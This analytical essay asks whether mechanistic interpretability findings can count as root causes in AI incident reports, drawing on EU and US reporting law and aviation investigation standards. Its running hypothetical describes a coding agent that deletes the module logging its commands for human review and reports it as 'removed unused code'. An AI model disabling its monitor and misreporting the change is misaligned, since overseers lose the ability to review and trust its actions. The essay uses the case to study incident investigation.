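# Can Mechanistic Explanations Serve as Root Causes in AI Incident Investigations?

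## What an AI incident investigation asks and what interpretability offers

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of an AI model produce a given behaviour and how those parts interact. An account of a model's behaviour in these terms is called a mechanistic explanation. Incident investigation is a much older practice, used in aviation, medicine and heavy industry, in which investigators reconstruct a harmful event, state its causes and recommend changes. The two fields have begun to overlap because European and American laws now require AI developers to report serious failures, and because a developer can examine the inside of a model far more closely than anyone can examine a pilot's brain. An accurate mechanistic explanation may still be the wrong thing to record as a root cause, which is roughly the underlying factor whose correction would have prevented the event.

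Suppose a company asks a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision) to speed up a slow test suite. The code base includes a small module that logs every command the agent issues and sends the log to a human reviewer. The agent deletes the module. The tests run faster, the agent's final summary lists "removed unused code", and nobody notices the deletion for two days.

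The agent may have deleted the logging module because logging slowed the tests and deleting it was the quickest way to finish the job. It may have been following instructions to clear out dead code, since nothing else in the code base called the module. Training may have left the model with a tendency to escape oversight, which would worry people most. The deletion can also be explained without reference to the model, by the fact that somebody gave an automated process write access to its own monitor. These explanations don't exclude each other, and each points to a different repair.

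An interpretability researcher might add another. When the agent produced the delete command, a pattern that usually accompanies text about surveillance was strongly present in the model's internal state. If the researcher suppresses that pattern in a replay, the deletion does not happen. The pattern could be the cause, part of the cause, or only a more detailed description of the same event.

### Incidents and incident reports

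The most widely borrowed definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote it in full. It counts "an event, circumstance or series of events" as an AI incident if an AI system, through the way people develop or use it or through a malfunction, "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm must be of a listed kind:

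- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the law protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

By this definition the deletion is probably a near miss rather than an incident, since nobody has yet been harmed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also counts "near harm", so the deletion would qualify there. Sidhu and colleagues treat this split between realised and potential harm as unresolved. It matters for the study of causes too, because an investigator who examines only realised harm will see few of the events in which a safeguard failed and luck prevented the harm.

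An incident report records what happened in a harmful or nearly harmful event, why it happened, and what should change. In practice, the explanation of why often lacks detail. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and none has required annotators to identify a layer or circuit in the model. One of these taxonomies sorts incidents by technical failure, with labels about as specific as "distributional bias", and annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential".

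### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses incidents in two places. The better known, Article 73, covers high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. Under the July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may file an incomplete report first and complete it later.

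A provider must send the first notification before anyone is likely to know much about causes. It must then investigate without delay, and the investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause of harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, had the system worked properly. This is the but-for test from negligence law. Indirect causation also counts, as when a system misreads a medical image and a physician who relies on that reading makes the wrong diagnosis. The test links a malfunction to a harm, both of which lie outside the model, while a mechanistic explanation links something inside the model to the malfunction. A provider could therefore show that a malfunction caused a harm without knowing what inside the model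 caused the malfunction.

Article 73 also contains a rule about evidence that interpretability researchers should care about. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes before it has told the authorities. The European Commission draft lists things to weigh here, including software updates to the components involved, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools, and changes to logs or decision-making algorithms. Experiments on a preserved copy of a model would seem to be safe under this rule. Retraining the deployed model to remove the suspect behaviour, and only then asking what caused it, would not. (In the example the agent has already destroyed some of the evidence itself.)

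It is unclear when these duties will take effect in practice. Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026), postponed the core rules for high-risk systems, including the provisions that classify a system as high-risk, to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another. Until then, a reporting duty for high-risk systems arguably has little to apply to, and the amended text does not settle the point. The same law makes the EU's AI Office, a body within the Commission, the supervisor where one company builds both the model and the system on top of it, with some exceptions. For those systems, the Office may order the company to provide access and explanations, retain data, and admit independent experts. This is the clearest basis in European law for someone outside the developer to ask to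 examine a model's internals.

A coding agent is not obviously a high-risk system anyway. The duty in Article 55 fits it better, since that article covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how its signatories will meet that duty. Companies may show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

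The code is the only text here that uses the words "root cause". Signatories must supply "a root cause analysis with a description of the model's outputs" that led to the incident, and the factors that contributed to those outputs. These factors must include the inputs used and any failures or circumventions of safety mitigations. The list is open-ended, so it could also include internal mechanisms, but the code doesn't mention them. A signatory could therefore write an acceptable analysis of the deleted module from the prompt, the access permissions and the missing alarm.

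The *Code of Practice for GPAI* allows more time for root cause analysis than its headline deadlines suggest. Signatories must file an initial report within two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, but this report need not contain the root cause analysis. They can add the analysis in later updates, which are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must include it in the final report, due no later than 60 days after resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures, so a company may have to choose its fix well before it finishes explaining the failure.

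In the United States, the relevant laws are state laws. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm (Sidhu et al.): theft or alteration of model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model causing death or injury. The fourth requires no harm and applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition,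 whereas an earlier version set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

That fourth clause comes close to the case of the deleted monitor. Deleting a module that looks unused is not a deceptive technique, but deleting it to avoid review and then describing it as unused code plausibly is. The developer therefore has to form a view about why the model deleted the module before deciding whether there is anything to report. Logs alone may not show which explanation is right, and evidence from inside the model would then be useful in a way it isn't under the other laws.

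Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### How a language model computes

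A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed during ordinary use. A coding agent combines a model with conventional software. The software gives the model the task and the files, runs any commands in its output, and adds the results to its input text for the next round.

The text first goes through a program that cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of (in a large model) several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. If *x* is the vector at one position in the text, a layer does approximately this, leaving out some rescaling:

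*h* = *x* + Attention(*x* and the vectors at earlier positions)

*x*′ = *h* + MLP(*h*)

In the attention step, several attention heads run in parallel. For each position, a head assigns weights, which sum to one, to that position and all earlier ones, then brings in a mixture of their information in those proportions. Only the heads move information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately.

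After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score *z*, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The scores become probabilities:

*p*(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is a setting called temperature, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. Generating a delete command might take a dozen such rounds, and generating the plan leading up to it might take thousands.

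A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text, as opposed to its fixed weights. Mechanistic explanations are built from activations, and an investigator who has the exact text, the weights and the settings can recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences. However, the exact text may be hard to obtain. Sidhu and colleagues point out that deployers may be unable to monitor the context that users supply, and that the memory systems of current agents may not support tracing an incident back through its steps.

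Random sampling complicates the question of why the agent deleted the module. Suppose investigators replay the session 100 times from the step before the deletion, and the agent deletes the module in 30 of them. Part of the answer is whatever made the chance of deletion about 30 percent. The rest is a random draw that has no interesting explanation.

A model also produces too many activations for anyone to read. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and uses vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a session of 50,000 tokens would produce about 33 billion activations even if only one vector were kept per layer and position. Researchers therefore need larger units.

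### Features and circuits

A single artificial neuron, one entry in one of these lists, works badly as a unit of analysis because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that appear to stand for concepts, such as French text, an error message or (in the example) surveillance. In the simplest version, a feature is a vector *d* of the same length as *x*, and its strength at some position is the product *d* · *x*, which is large when the activations point in that direction and near zero when they don't. The word "appear" is needed because the researcher attaches the label, usually after reading the passages on which the feature is strongest.

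A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. The standard small example comes from indirect object identification, a task Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model receives the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the natural next word is "Mary". The researchers measured how strongly the model prefers the right name by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary".

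Their circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads. Its main path in effect finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before and mark the second occurrence as a repeat. Others carry this mark to the end of the sentence, where it steers the last group of heads away from "John", so they copy "Mary" from earlier in the text into the output. Wang and colleagues supported this account by intervening on the model, chiefly with ablation (neutralising a component to see what changes) and activation patching (replacing an activation with its value from another run).

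This is close to the easiest case for interpretability. The model is small, the correct answer is a single token, and Wang and colleagues could generate as many sentences of the same form as they liked. Their circuit is a general account of how the model usually gets the answer right across those sentences. An incident investigator has to explain why something went wrong in a single event, spread over thousands of tokens in a model perhaps a thousand times larger, with no agreed right answer to measure against.

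### Hopes and doubts

Some researchers nonetheless expect the methods to extend that far. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) lists finding the mechanisms behind AI failures as an open problem for governance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a long survey of the field, starts from the concern that behavioural tests can miss failures such as deception, which is a reason to want internal evidence. But it also says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the critical failures that behavioural methods handle poorly. Among the field's risks, it lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding, which could do a lot of damage in an incident report.

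Insurers have a financial reason to want good explanations of failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims, and keep panels of technical specialists ready to respond. To judge risk in advance, it recommends performance evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and a review of the customer's safeguards. None of the actions in its overview involves examining a model's internals. By the paper's figures, the length of task that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. That pace suggests one reason for caution about examining internals, since few customers may still be running a model by the time investigators have spent half a year establishing a mechanism in it.

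The bluntest objection comes from Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), who argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, that the whole aim is mistaken. Models are complex systems, like weather or brains, and nobody forecasts the weather by tracking molecules. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fits in a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed so large a model. An explanation that short has to leave out the many unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks often arise in those cases.

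They also appeal to the track record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task, and found a group of components that seemed responsible. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained less of the behaviour. Work that takes months per task is poorly suited to even the longer reporting deadlines. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons at once. Hendrycks helped to develop this approach, called representation engineering, so they are not neutral about where the effort should go. The two approaches are also less distinct than the essay suggests, since a feature in the sense above is itself usually a pattern across many neurons.

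The compression argument is strongest against a complete explanation of a model, which an incident investigator doesn't need. The delete command is a single event, and a paragraph explaining it can leave out nearly everything else the model does without being less useful. The investigator also doesn't risk overlooking the edge case, because the edge case is the event under investigation.

But investigations exist to prevent the next event, and for that purpose the objection still mostly holds. Suppose analysts trace the deletion to the surveillance pattern and confirm it on replays of that one session. Nothing in the essay refutes that finding. If they then predict that the same pattern will be at work the next time an agent disables a safeguard, in another code base with another prompt, they are generalising from a case chosen for being unusual. The Chinchilla result shows that a small change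 in the setting can weaken such a generalisation.

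## What accident investigators count as a cause, and how sure they must be

Accident investigation agencies define "cause" differently, and some have stopped using the word. Whether a mechanistic explanation qualifies therefore depends partly on which definition an investigator adopts. The definitions differ mainly on whether a cause must be a factor whose removal would have prevented this event, whether correcting it must prevent the next one, and whether it must lie in an organisation rather than in a machine or a person.

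### The definitions

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for aircraft accident investigations in Annex 13 to the convention that governs civil aviation. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from the international federation of airline pilots, quotes the wording then in force, which defines causes as actions, omissions, events or conditions "which led to the accident or incident".

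The phrase "led to" doesn't help much in deciding what counts as a cause. In *Root Cause Analysis*, a set of definitions drafted for an international standard, Ladkin (2012) objects to the same phrase in an engineering vocabulary. He imagines seeing smoke near his house, cycling off in a hurry without watching for nails on the road, and getting a puncture. The smoke led to the puncture, and without the smoke he would have avoided the nails, but calling the smoke a cause of the puncture seems wrong.

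Annex 13 is more precise about contributing factors than about causes. The absence of a contributing factor would have "reduced the probability" of the accident or made its consequences less severe. ICAO's reporting manual gives the test for causes that Annex 13 lacks. As quoted in ICAO's *Conclusions in Final Reports* (2008), a cause is something whose elimination "would have prevented the occurrence" or lessened the injuries or damage.

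NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) distinguishes proximate causes from root causes. A proximate cause comes immediately before the outcome, directly produces it and, "if eliminated or modified", would have prevented it. A root cause is a factor that contributed to or created the proximate cause, and eliminating or modifying it would also have prevented the outcome. For example, when the lights go out, the proximate cause is a blown fuse, the short circuit that blew it is what NASA calls an intermediate cause, and the root cause is a maintenance budget too small to keep the wiring in order. An engineer who replaces the fuse and repairs the wire but leaves the budget unchanged can expect similar failures elsewhere in the building.

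The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) compared several such definitions when it designed its own method. Its *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) quotes a 1997 US Department of Energy guide, which defines root causes as conditions or events that "if corrected or eliminated, would prevent recurrence". In its version, NASA mentions recurrence only when describing the purpose of the analysis.

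U.S. law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to establish the "cause or probable cause" of accidents, but the section of the U.S. Code's *Title 49* that imposes this duty defines neither term. The NTSB investigator's manual gives a working definition of a probable cause as whatever "most probably caused the accident to occur", and adds that the accident would not have happened without it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) quotes the manual by way of a RAND study from 2000.

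The ATSB uses a single term, "contributing factor". Its *Investigation report terminology* defines this as an event or condition that increases safety risk and without which the occurrence would probably not have happened, its consequences would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed.

| Term | Would its absence have prevented this event? | Must correcting it prevent the next one? | Must it be organisational? |
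|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, cause | Annex 13 gives no test; in the manual, yes, or it would have reduced the harm | No | No, but reports should also list deeper systemic causes |
| ICAO, contributing factor | Lower probability or severity is enough | No | No |
| NASA, proximate cause | Yes | No | No |
| NASA, root cause | Yes | Not by definition, but this is the purpose of the analysis | In practice yes, unless the data run out |
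| US Department of Energy, root cause | Not stated | Yes | No |
| NTSB, probable cause | The statute gives no test; in the manual, yes | No | No |
| ATSB, contributing factor | Probably, or less harm, or one fewer contributing factor | No, but it must be the kind of thing that raises future risk | No |

NASA and the ATSB use "contributing factor" in opposite senses. NASA's definition covers only factors whose removal would not by itself have prevented the outcome, which excludes any factor that passes the but-for test. The ATSB defines a contributing factor as one that passes a probabilistic version of that test. Anyone who uses the term in an AI incident report should probably specify which agency's definition they mean.

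If the finding about the surveillance pattern is correct, and the agent would not have deleted the logging module without that pattern, the pattern would be a reasonable proximate cause in NASA's sense. It would be a root cause in the Department of Energy's sense only if correcting it prevented later deletions, which a replay of one session cannot show. It would almost certainly not be a root cause for NASA. NASA's formal definition of a root cause allows for events and conditions, but NASA instructs analysts to continue until they reach organisational factors, and its summary puts organisational or systemic problems at the bottom of the tree.

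### Blame, liability and the word "cause"

The ATSB's dislike of "cause" goes back to 1983. Until then, its predecessor in aviation gave a single cause in each report. That year a tribunal criticised it for naming only a pilot's action as the cause of an accident and leaving out other causal factors. The agency switched to "significant factors", meaning those without which the accident would not have occurred. Investigators read this strictly and listed a factor only when they were certain or nearly certain of it. As a result, they listed mostly technical failures and pilots' actions, which they could be nearly certain about, and rarely included the organisational problems behind them.

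The ATSB gives two reasons for using "contributing factor" instead of "cause". Lawyers and the public associate "cause" with responsibility and blame, and philosophers have never settled what a cause is. IFALPA adds that when a report has a section headed "causes", journalists often read nothing else and reduce several hundred pages of analysis to a few easily avoidable errors. It lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay among the countries whose investigators do not use the word.

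There is a reasonable case for continuing to name causes. Some governments told ICAO in 2008 that if the official investigators didn't name a cause, interested parties would supply their own and might get it wrong. According to ICAO's record, the meeting that considered the question agreed on "causes and contributing factors", which let each country continue much as before.

Legislators have also tried to keep safety findings out of lawsuits. In the United States, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b) bars any part of an NTSB accident report from use in a suit for damages over the accident. Under the *Definitions* section of the Code of Federal Regulations on such reports, the report containing the Board's determinations, including the probable cause, is inadmissible, but the factual report describing what investigators found is admissible. A court may therefore hear, for example, that a fuel line had broken,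 but must decide for itself why the aeroplane crashed.

In practice, NTSB investigations are not fully separate from litigation. According to the RAND study, lawyers on all sides described the NTSB's findings as a "roadmap to liability" and waited for them before pursuing their claims. The study also found that "probable" had no fixed meaning within the NTSB, because everyone demanded more certainty when an accident attracted more public attention.

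AI developers have less protection than this. A company that signed the EU's Code of Practice sends its root cause analysis to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and the Commission can penalise the company. Because the company writes the analysis and has an interest in its findings, it has a reason to prefer causes that sound technical and local, such as "an unexpected internal feature", over causes such as "we gave the agent write access to its own monitor". Mechanistic findings can still be true, but readers should watch for what a report leaves out.

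### Testing a factor

The ATSB is unusual in having published its method in detail. Investigators first collect potential factors, partly by working through a five-level model of how accidents develop. The levels run from the events themselves through individual actions, local conditions and risk controls to organisational influences. Investigators use the model only to identify potential factors, and they then test each one.

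1. The test for existence establishes whether the event or condition was really there. Investigators look for its expected symptoms, for reasons why it would have arisen, and for a history of it.
2. The test for influence establishes whether the factor affected the occurrence, its severity, or another contributing factor. Investigators first decide which of these they are claiming, then consider timing, plausibility, known history of such influence, the assumptions they need, and alternative explanations.
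3. If a factor existed but fails the test for influence, the test for importance establishes whether it deserves further analysis anyway.

The investigators treat each key finding as unproven at first and fill in an evidence table for it. In separate columns, they list each item of evidence, comment on its strengths and weaknesses, and record whether it supports the finding, opposes it, has no effect or leaves them unsure. They must include all the evidence against the finding, as well as anything they would expect to see if it were true but have not seen.

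The standard for passing is "probable". The ATSB now defines this as a likelihood of 66 percent or more, which it places between the civil courts' balance of probabilities (more than 50 percent) and the criminal courts' proof beyond reasonable doubt. The figure comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. The ATSB's guidelines briefly used 75 percent before 2007, a difference the agency regarded as minimal in practice. NASA's standard is looser, because an analyst may call a cause "probable" if there is more evidence for it than against it.

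If a factor doesn't meet the standard but still matters for safety, the ATSB lists it as an "other factor that increased risk". This category includes factors that probably did not contribute and factors for which there was too little evidence to decide. Many interpretability findings seem to fit the second group. A developer could report that a model has a feature associated with evading oversight, that the feature was active during the incident, and that nobody could establish whether it made any difference. Reporting this would be more useful than omitting the feature and more honest than listing it as a cause.

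The existence test covers two separate claims about the surveillance pattern. The first is that the numbers that make up the pattern were present when the model produced the delete command, which is almost certain and which a replay can confirm. The second is that those numbers represent surveillance, which is an interpretation and needs its own evidence. To test influence, investigators can replay the run with the pattern suppressed. This gives more direct evidence than investigators of ship or aircraft accidents usually get, because they cannot rerun a voyage or flight with one thing changed.

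Read literally, the ATSB's wording can be too permissive for a system that samples at random. In the earlier example, the agent deleted the module in 30 of 100 replays and left it alone in the other 70, although the investigators had changed nothing. *Any* factor would then pass, because without it the deletion would "probably" not have happened. The investigators have to compare the deletion rates with and without the factor. If suppressing the pattern cuts the deletions from 30 in 100 to 5 in 100, at most 5 of every 30 deletions would have happened anyway. At least 25 of the 30, or 83 percent, depended on the pattern, which meets the 66 percent standard. If suppression only cuts the deletions to 20 in 100, at least 10 of the 30, or a third, depended on the pattern, and the finding fails unless there is other evidence. Both percentages ignore sampling error, which matters with only 100 replays.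 ICAO's definition of a contributing factor avoids this problem because it refers to a reduced probability.

The ATSB also excludes events and conditions that pass the but-for test but don't increase risk. Suppose a train driver arrives at work ten minutes late, so the train leaves ten minutes late and hits a bus at a level crossing. The train would have missed the bus if it had left on time, but leaving late doesn't make a train more dangerous, so the lateness is not a safety factor and cannot be a contributing one. Interpretability researchers need a similar filter, because a language model contains many components without which it could not write a command at all. Disabling any of them would have saved the logging module, but that doesn't make them the cause of the deletion.

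### One link at a time

Under the third alternative in the ATSB's definition, a factor can qualify by contributing to another contributing factor. The ATSB calls this the link-by-link approach. Courts, coroners and most other agencies instead judge each factor by its relation to the accident itself, which the ATSB calls the relative-to-occurrence approach.

The ATSB's example is a ship that runs aground. The shift roster left the first mate fatigued, the fatigue affected the first mate's actions, and those actions put the ship aground. An ATSB investigator judges each step separately. If all three are probable, the roster is a contributing factor.

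Suppose the investigator gives each step a probability of 0.7, and suppose the steps are independent, so that learning that one holds says nothing about the others. The probability that the whole chain holds is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

Each of the three links passes the 66 percent standard, but the whole chain has about a one in three chance of being true, so a civil court would reject the roster as a cause of the grounding. For the chain to reach 66 percent, each link would need a probability of about 87 percent.

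The figure of 0.34 depends on the links being independent. If they tend to be true or false together, perhaps because they all depend on the same witness, the chain's probability could be as high as 0.7. If no two links could be wrong at once, it could be as low as 0.1. There may also be other routes from the roster to the grounding, which would raise the probability that the roster contributed to it. The multiplication is therefore a rough guide, but it does show how quickly a chain's probability falls as moderately certain links are added.

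The ATSB acknowledges this, calculating that two links at 67 percent can leave a factor with only a 45 percent chance of having influenced the event two steps later. For remote factors, it says, an investigator may be able to claim only that the accident "may" not have happened without them. It defends the approach on the grounds that correcting the factors furthest from the accident, such as rosters, training policies and regulators' inspection habits, would prevent the most accidents, though these factors are also the hardest to connect to any particular one. An agency that insists on a strong connection to the accident will keep finding fault with pilots instead of these remote factors.

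Critics challenged the standard at the inquest into a fatal 2005 crash near Lockhart River in Queensland. Australia's aviation regulator, whose oversight the ATSB had listed among the contributing factors, told the inquest that 66 percent was too low to identify causes reliably. The coroner also thought it misguided to measure judgements about human behaviour so precisely, and he saw no good reason to apply one standard to every finding when courts require stronger evidence for more serious allegations.

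The ATSB replied that it had meant 66 percent as a guide to what "probable" means, not as a measurement, and that any other standard would raise the same difficulty. It told the regulator that it was not determining causes in the legal sense, and that under a stricter standard it would identify fewer problems for anyone to fix. It also said that demanding more evidence for findings that embarrass somebody would distort its statistics, because the same error would count as a factor in a harmless incident but not in a fatal one. In its comments on a draft, the regulator later accepted that the link-by-link approach was preferable if prevention was the only aim, but it remained worried about how the public would understand the findings.

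I think that worry applies to AI too, though people inside the field could also make the misreading.

 

An AI report might trace the deletion from a choice of training data to a tendency in the model, from the tendency to the surveillance pattern, and from the pattern to the delete command. If each link has a 0.7 probability of being correct given the links before it, there is about a one in three chance that the training data contributed to the deletion in this way. If changing the data takes little time and money, the developer should probably do it anyway. But nobody should cite the report as showing that the training data caused the incident.

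AI investigators also have less excuse for leaving a long chain untested. The ATSB multiplies judgements because it has no alternative, but an AI developer can sometimes test the whole chain at once by changing the first factor and rerunning everything after it. This takes an afternoon if the factor is a prompt or a permission, but it may require training another model if the factor is training data.

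The standard of proof matters as much as the approach. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins judges each causal link separately and accepts any that is more likely than not. He finds many organisational factors, but concedes that they are causes only in a weak sense (a chain of three links, each 51 percent likely, is only 13 percent likely as a whole). Ladkin also judges each link separately but demands near certainty, and according to the ATSB his analyses rarely get beyond the risk controls.

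### The single root cause, and where the search stops

Investigators using these methods do not expect to end with one cause. ICAO describes accidents as needing several factors, "each one necessary but in itself not sufficient" to get through a system's defences. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a workshop report on what computer security could borrow from aviation, explains that engineers of high-reliability systems have deliberately removed the single points of failure, so whatever still goes wrong has to involve several things at once. The report criticises security guidance for telling investigators to look for "root causes", and recommends "contributing factors" instead. The EU's Code of Practice for AI uses the older term, root cause, but also requires the factors that contributed.

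Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that the analyst chooses where any causal chain starts, since there is always an earlier event. She also points out that accidents can happen when every component works as its designers specified, because of how the components interact. An investigator looking for the broken part will find nothing, or will blame the person closest to the accident. An organisation that believes it has found *the* root cause tends to fix it and stop, leaving in place whatever produced it. Leveson would rather treat an accident as a failure of control and establish which safety constraints the system should have enforced and why it didn't.

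The deletion of the logging module fits her description well. No component malfunctioned: the agent made the tests faster, as instructed, and the permission system allowed a deletion that it was configured to allow. Investigators who assume that the model contains a faulty component could spend a long time searching for one that may not exist.

Her argument counts against reporting a mechanism as the only cause, but much less against listing it alongside the permissions, the missing alarm and the instructions.

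If there is always an earlier event, investigators have to stop somewhere. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied human error in industrial plants, argued in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) that they stop for practical reasons. They trace events backwards until they reach one that is familiar enough to be accepted as an explanation and for which they know a remedy. Sometimes they stop because they run out of information. Rasmussen thought this helped explain why so many investigations ended with an operator's mistake, because it is hard to trace what led a person to act as they did.

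Interpretability changes the situation he described because it lets investigators keep tracing causes through the model, but it also gives them a new place to stop. A team that knows how to find and suppress features will tend to end its search at a feature, just as a security team will tend to end at a permission. Each team will have found something familiar that it knows how to fix, and may take it for the root cause.

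The agencies' own rules partly confirm Rasmussen's point, because how far back investigators trace the causes depends partly on what people can fix. NASA tells analysts to keep asking why until they reach organisational factors, run out of data, or arrive at a problem that neither NASA nor its contractors can correct. The ATSB tells its investigators to continue while they keep finding significant problems that somebody could practicably address, and to stop once no organisation could reasonably be expected to deal with the remaining factors.

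Ladkin defines a root cause as a necessary causal factor with no causal predecessor under the stopping rule, and requires analysts to state and justify that rule. Two analysts with the same facts but different rules may therefore name different root causes without either having made a mistake. He also objects to defining root cause analysis in terms of correcting causes, as one international standard does. If a car entered a bend too fast, nobody can remove that cause, because it has already happened. Some investigations aim to assign responsibility, so they must identify causes whether or not anyone can correct them.

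He is right that explaining an event and preventing the next one are different jobs, and prevention is much more speculative. An Australian Senate committee reviewed the investigation of an air ambulance accident. In its chapter on *The ATSB's accident investigation processes*, the committee objected mainly to the ATSB's forecasts of future risk, which it called "highly subjective", and recommended that the ATSB concentrate on the factors that had allowed the accident to happen. A claim that correcting some feature will stop agents from disabling monitors is the same kind of forecast.

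For prevention, the ATSB focuses most on what it calls safety issues, which are problems that could affect future operations and that belong to an organisation or a system rather than to one individual or one moment. A pilot's tiredness on a particular night is not a safety issue, though it may point to one in the roster. This distinction is harder to apply to a model. The surveillance pattern in one session resembles the pilot's tiredness, since it was present at one time and place. But every copy of the model has the same weights, so a general tendency to produce that pattern and act on it would be more like a design fault in a whole fleet of aircraft. Investigators would need evidence from many sessions to show that the model has this tendency.

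### Causes without a known mechanism

Investigators often name a cause without knowing how it came about. On 30 May 1999 a Cessna 206 lost engine power over a residential area of New Jersey, hit trees during a forced landing and caught fire. The pilot later died. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* lists the probable cause as a power loss "for undetermined reason(s)" over terrain unsuitable for landing.

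The investigators found fuel in both wings and in the lines, and no debris in the filter. After repairing some impact damage, they ran the engine in a test cell, where it performed satisfactorily at full throttle. With the electric fuel pump switched on and the throttle pulled back, however, it ran rough and quit at about 1,000 revolutions per minute, and under some conditions it flooded and would not restart. The NTSB still recorded the reason the engine had stopped as undetermined. The tests had shown a mechanism that could stop the engine, but they had not shown that it did so in the accident.

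The same restraint would suit an AI investigation. If a researcher can make a model delete its monitor by strengthening a feature, they have shown that the feature can cause a deletion, but not yet that it caused the one under investigation.

The Cessna finding also shows how a missing mechanism can leave investigators without a fix to recommend. NTSB records from 1983 to 1996 contained 11 other accidents in which a Cessna 206 lost power for no known reason. Investigators had examined the aircraft in eight of them and found nothing to explain the loss. Each time, they could truthfully say that the loss of power had brought the aeroplane down, but they could not name a part to replace. The developer of the coding agent would be better off, because it could report that the agent deleted the logging module for undetermined reasons while holding write access to it, and then remove that access.

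## Necessary causes, sufficient causes and backup mechanisms

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie considers fire investigators who conclude that an electrical short circuit caused a fire that partly burned a house. The short circuit wasn't necessary for the house to catch fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have set it alight. It wasn't sufficient either, since there would have been no fire if nothing flammable had been nearby or if a sprinkler had been in the right spot. Mackie asks what the investigators, who know all this, mean when they say the short circuit caused the fire.

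Mackie answered that the short circuit belonged to a group of conditions, along with the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler. Together the three guaranteed a fire, but no two of them would have produced it without the third. Other groups, such as one that included the oil stove, could also have burned the house. The short circuit was therefore an insufficient but necessary part of a group that was itself unnecessary but sufficient for the fire. Mackie called this an INUS condition, after the initials of those four adjectives.

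In symbols, let X stand for the rest of A's group and Y for all the other groups that would produce the result P. Then A is an INUS condition of P if P happens exactly when (A and X) or Y happens, and neither A nor X is sufficient alone. On this account, someone who says that A caused P on a particular occasion is usually claiming four things:

1. A is at least an INUS condition of P. ("At least" covers simpler cases, such as a factor that is sufficient by itself.)
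2. A was present.
3. X was present.
4. Every group in Y that doesn't include A was absent.

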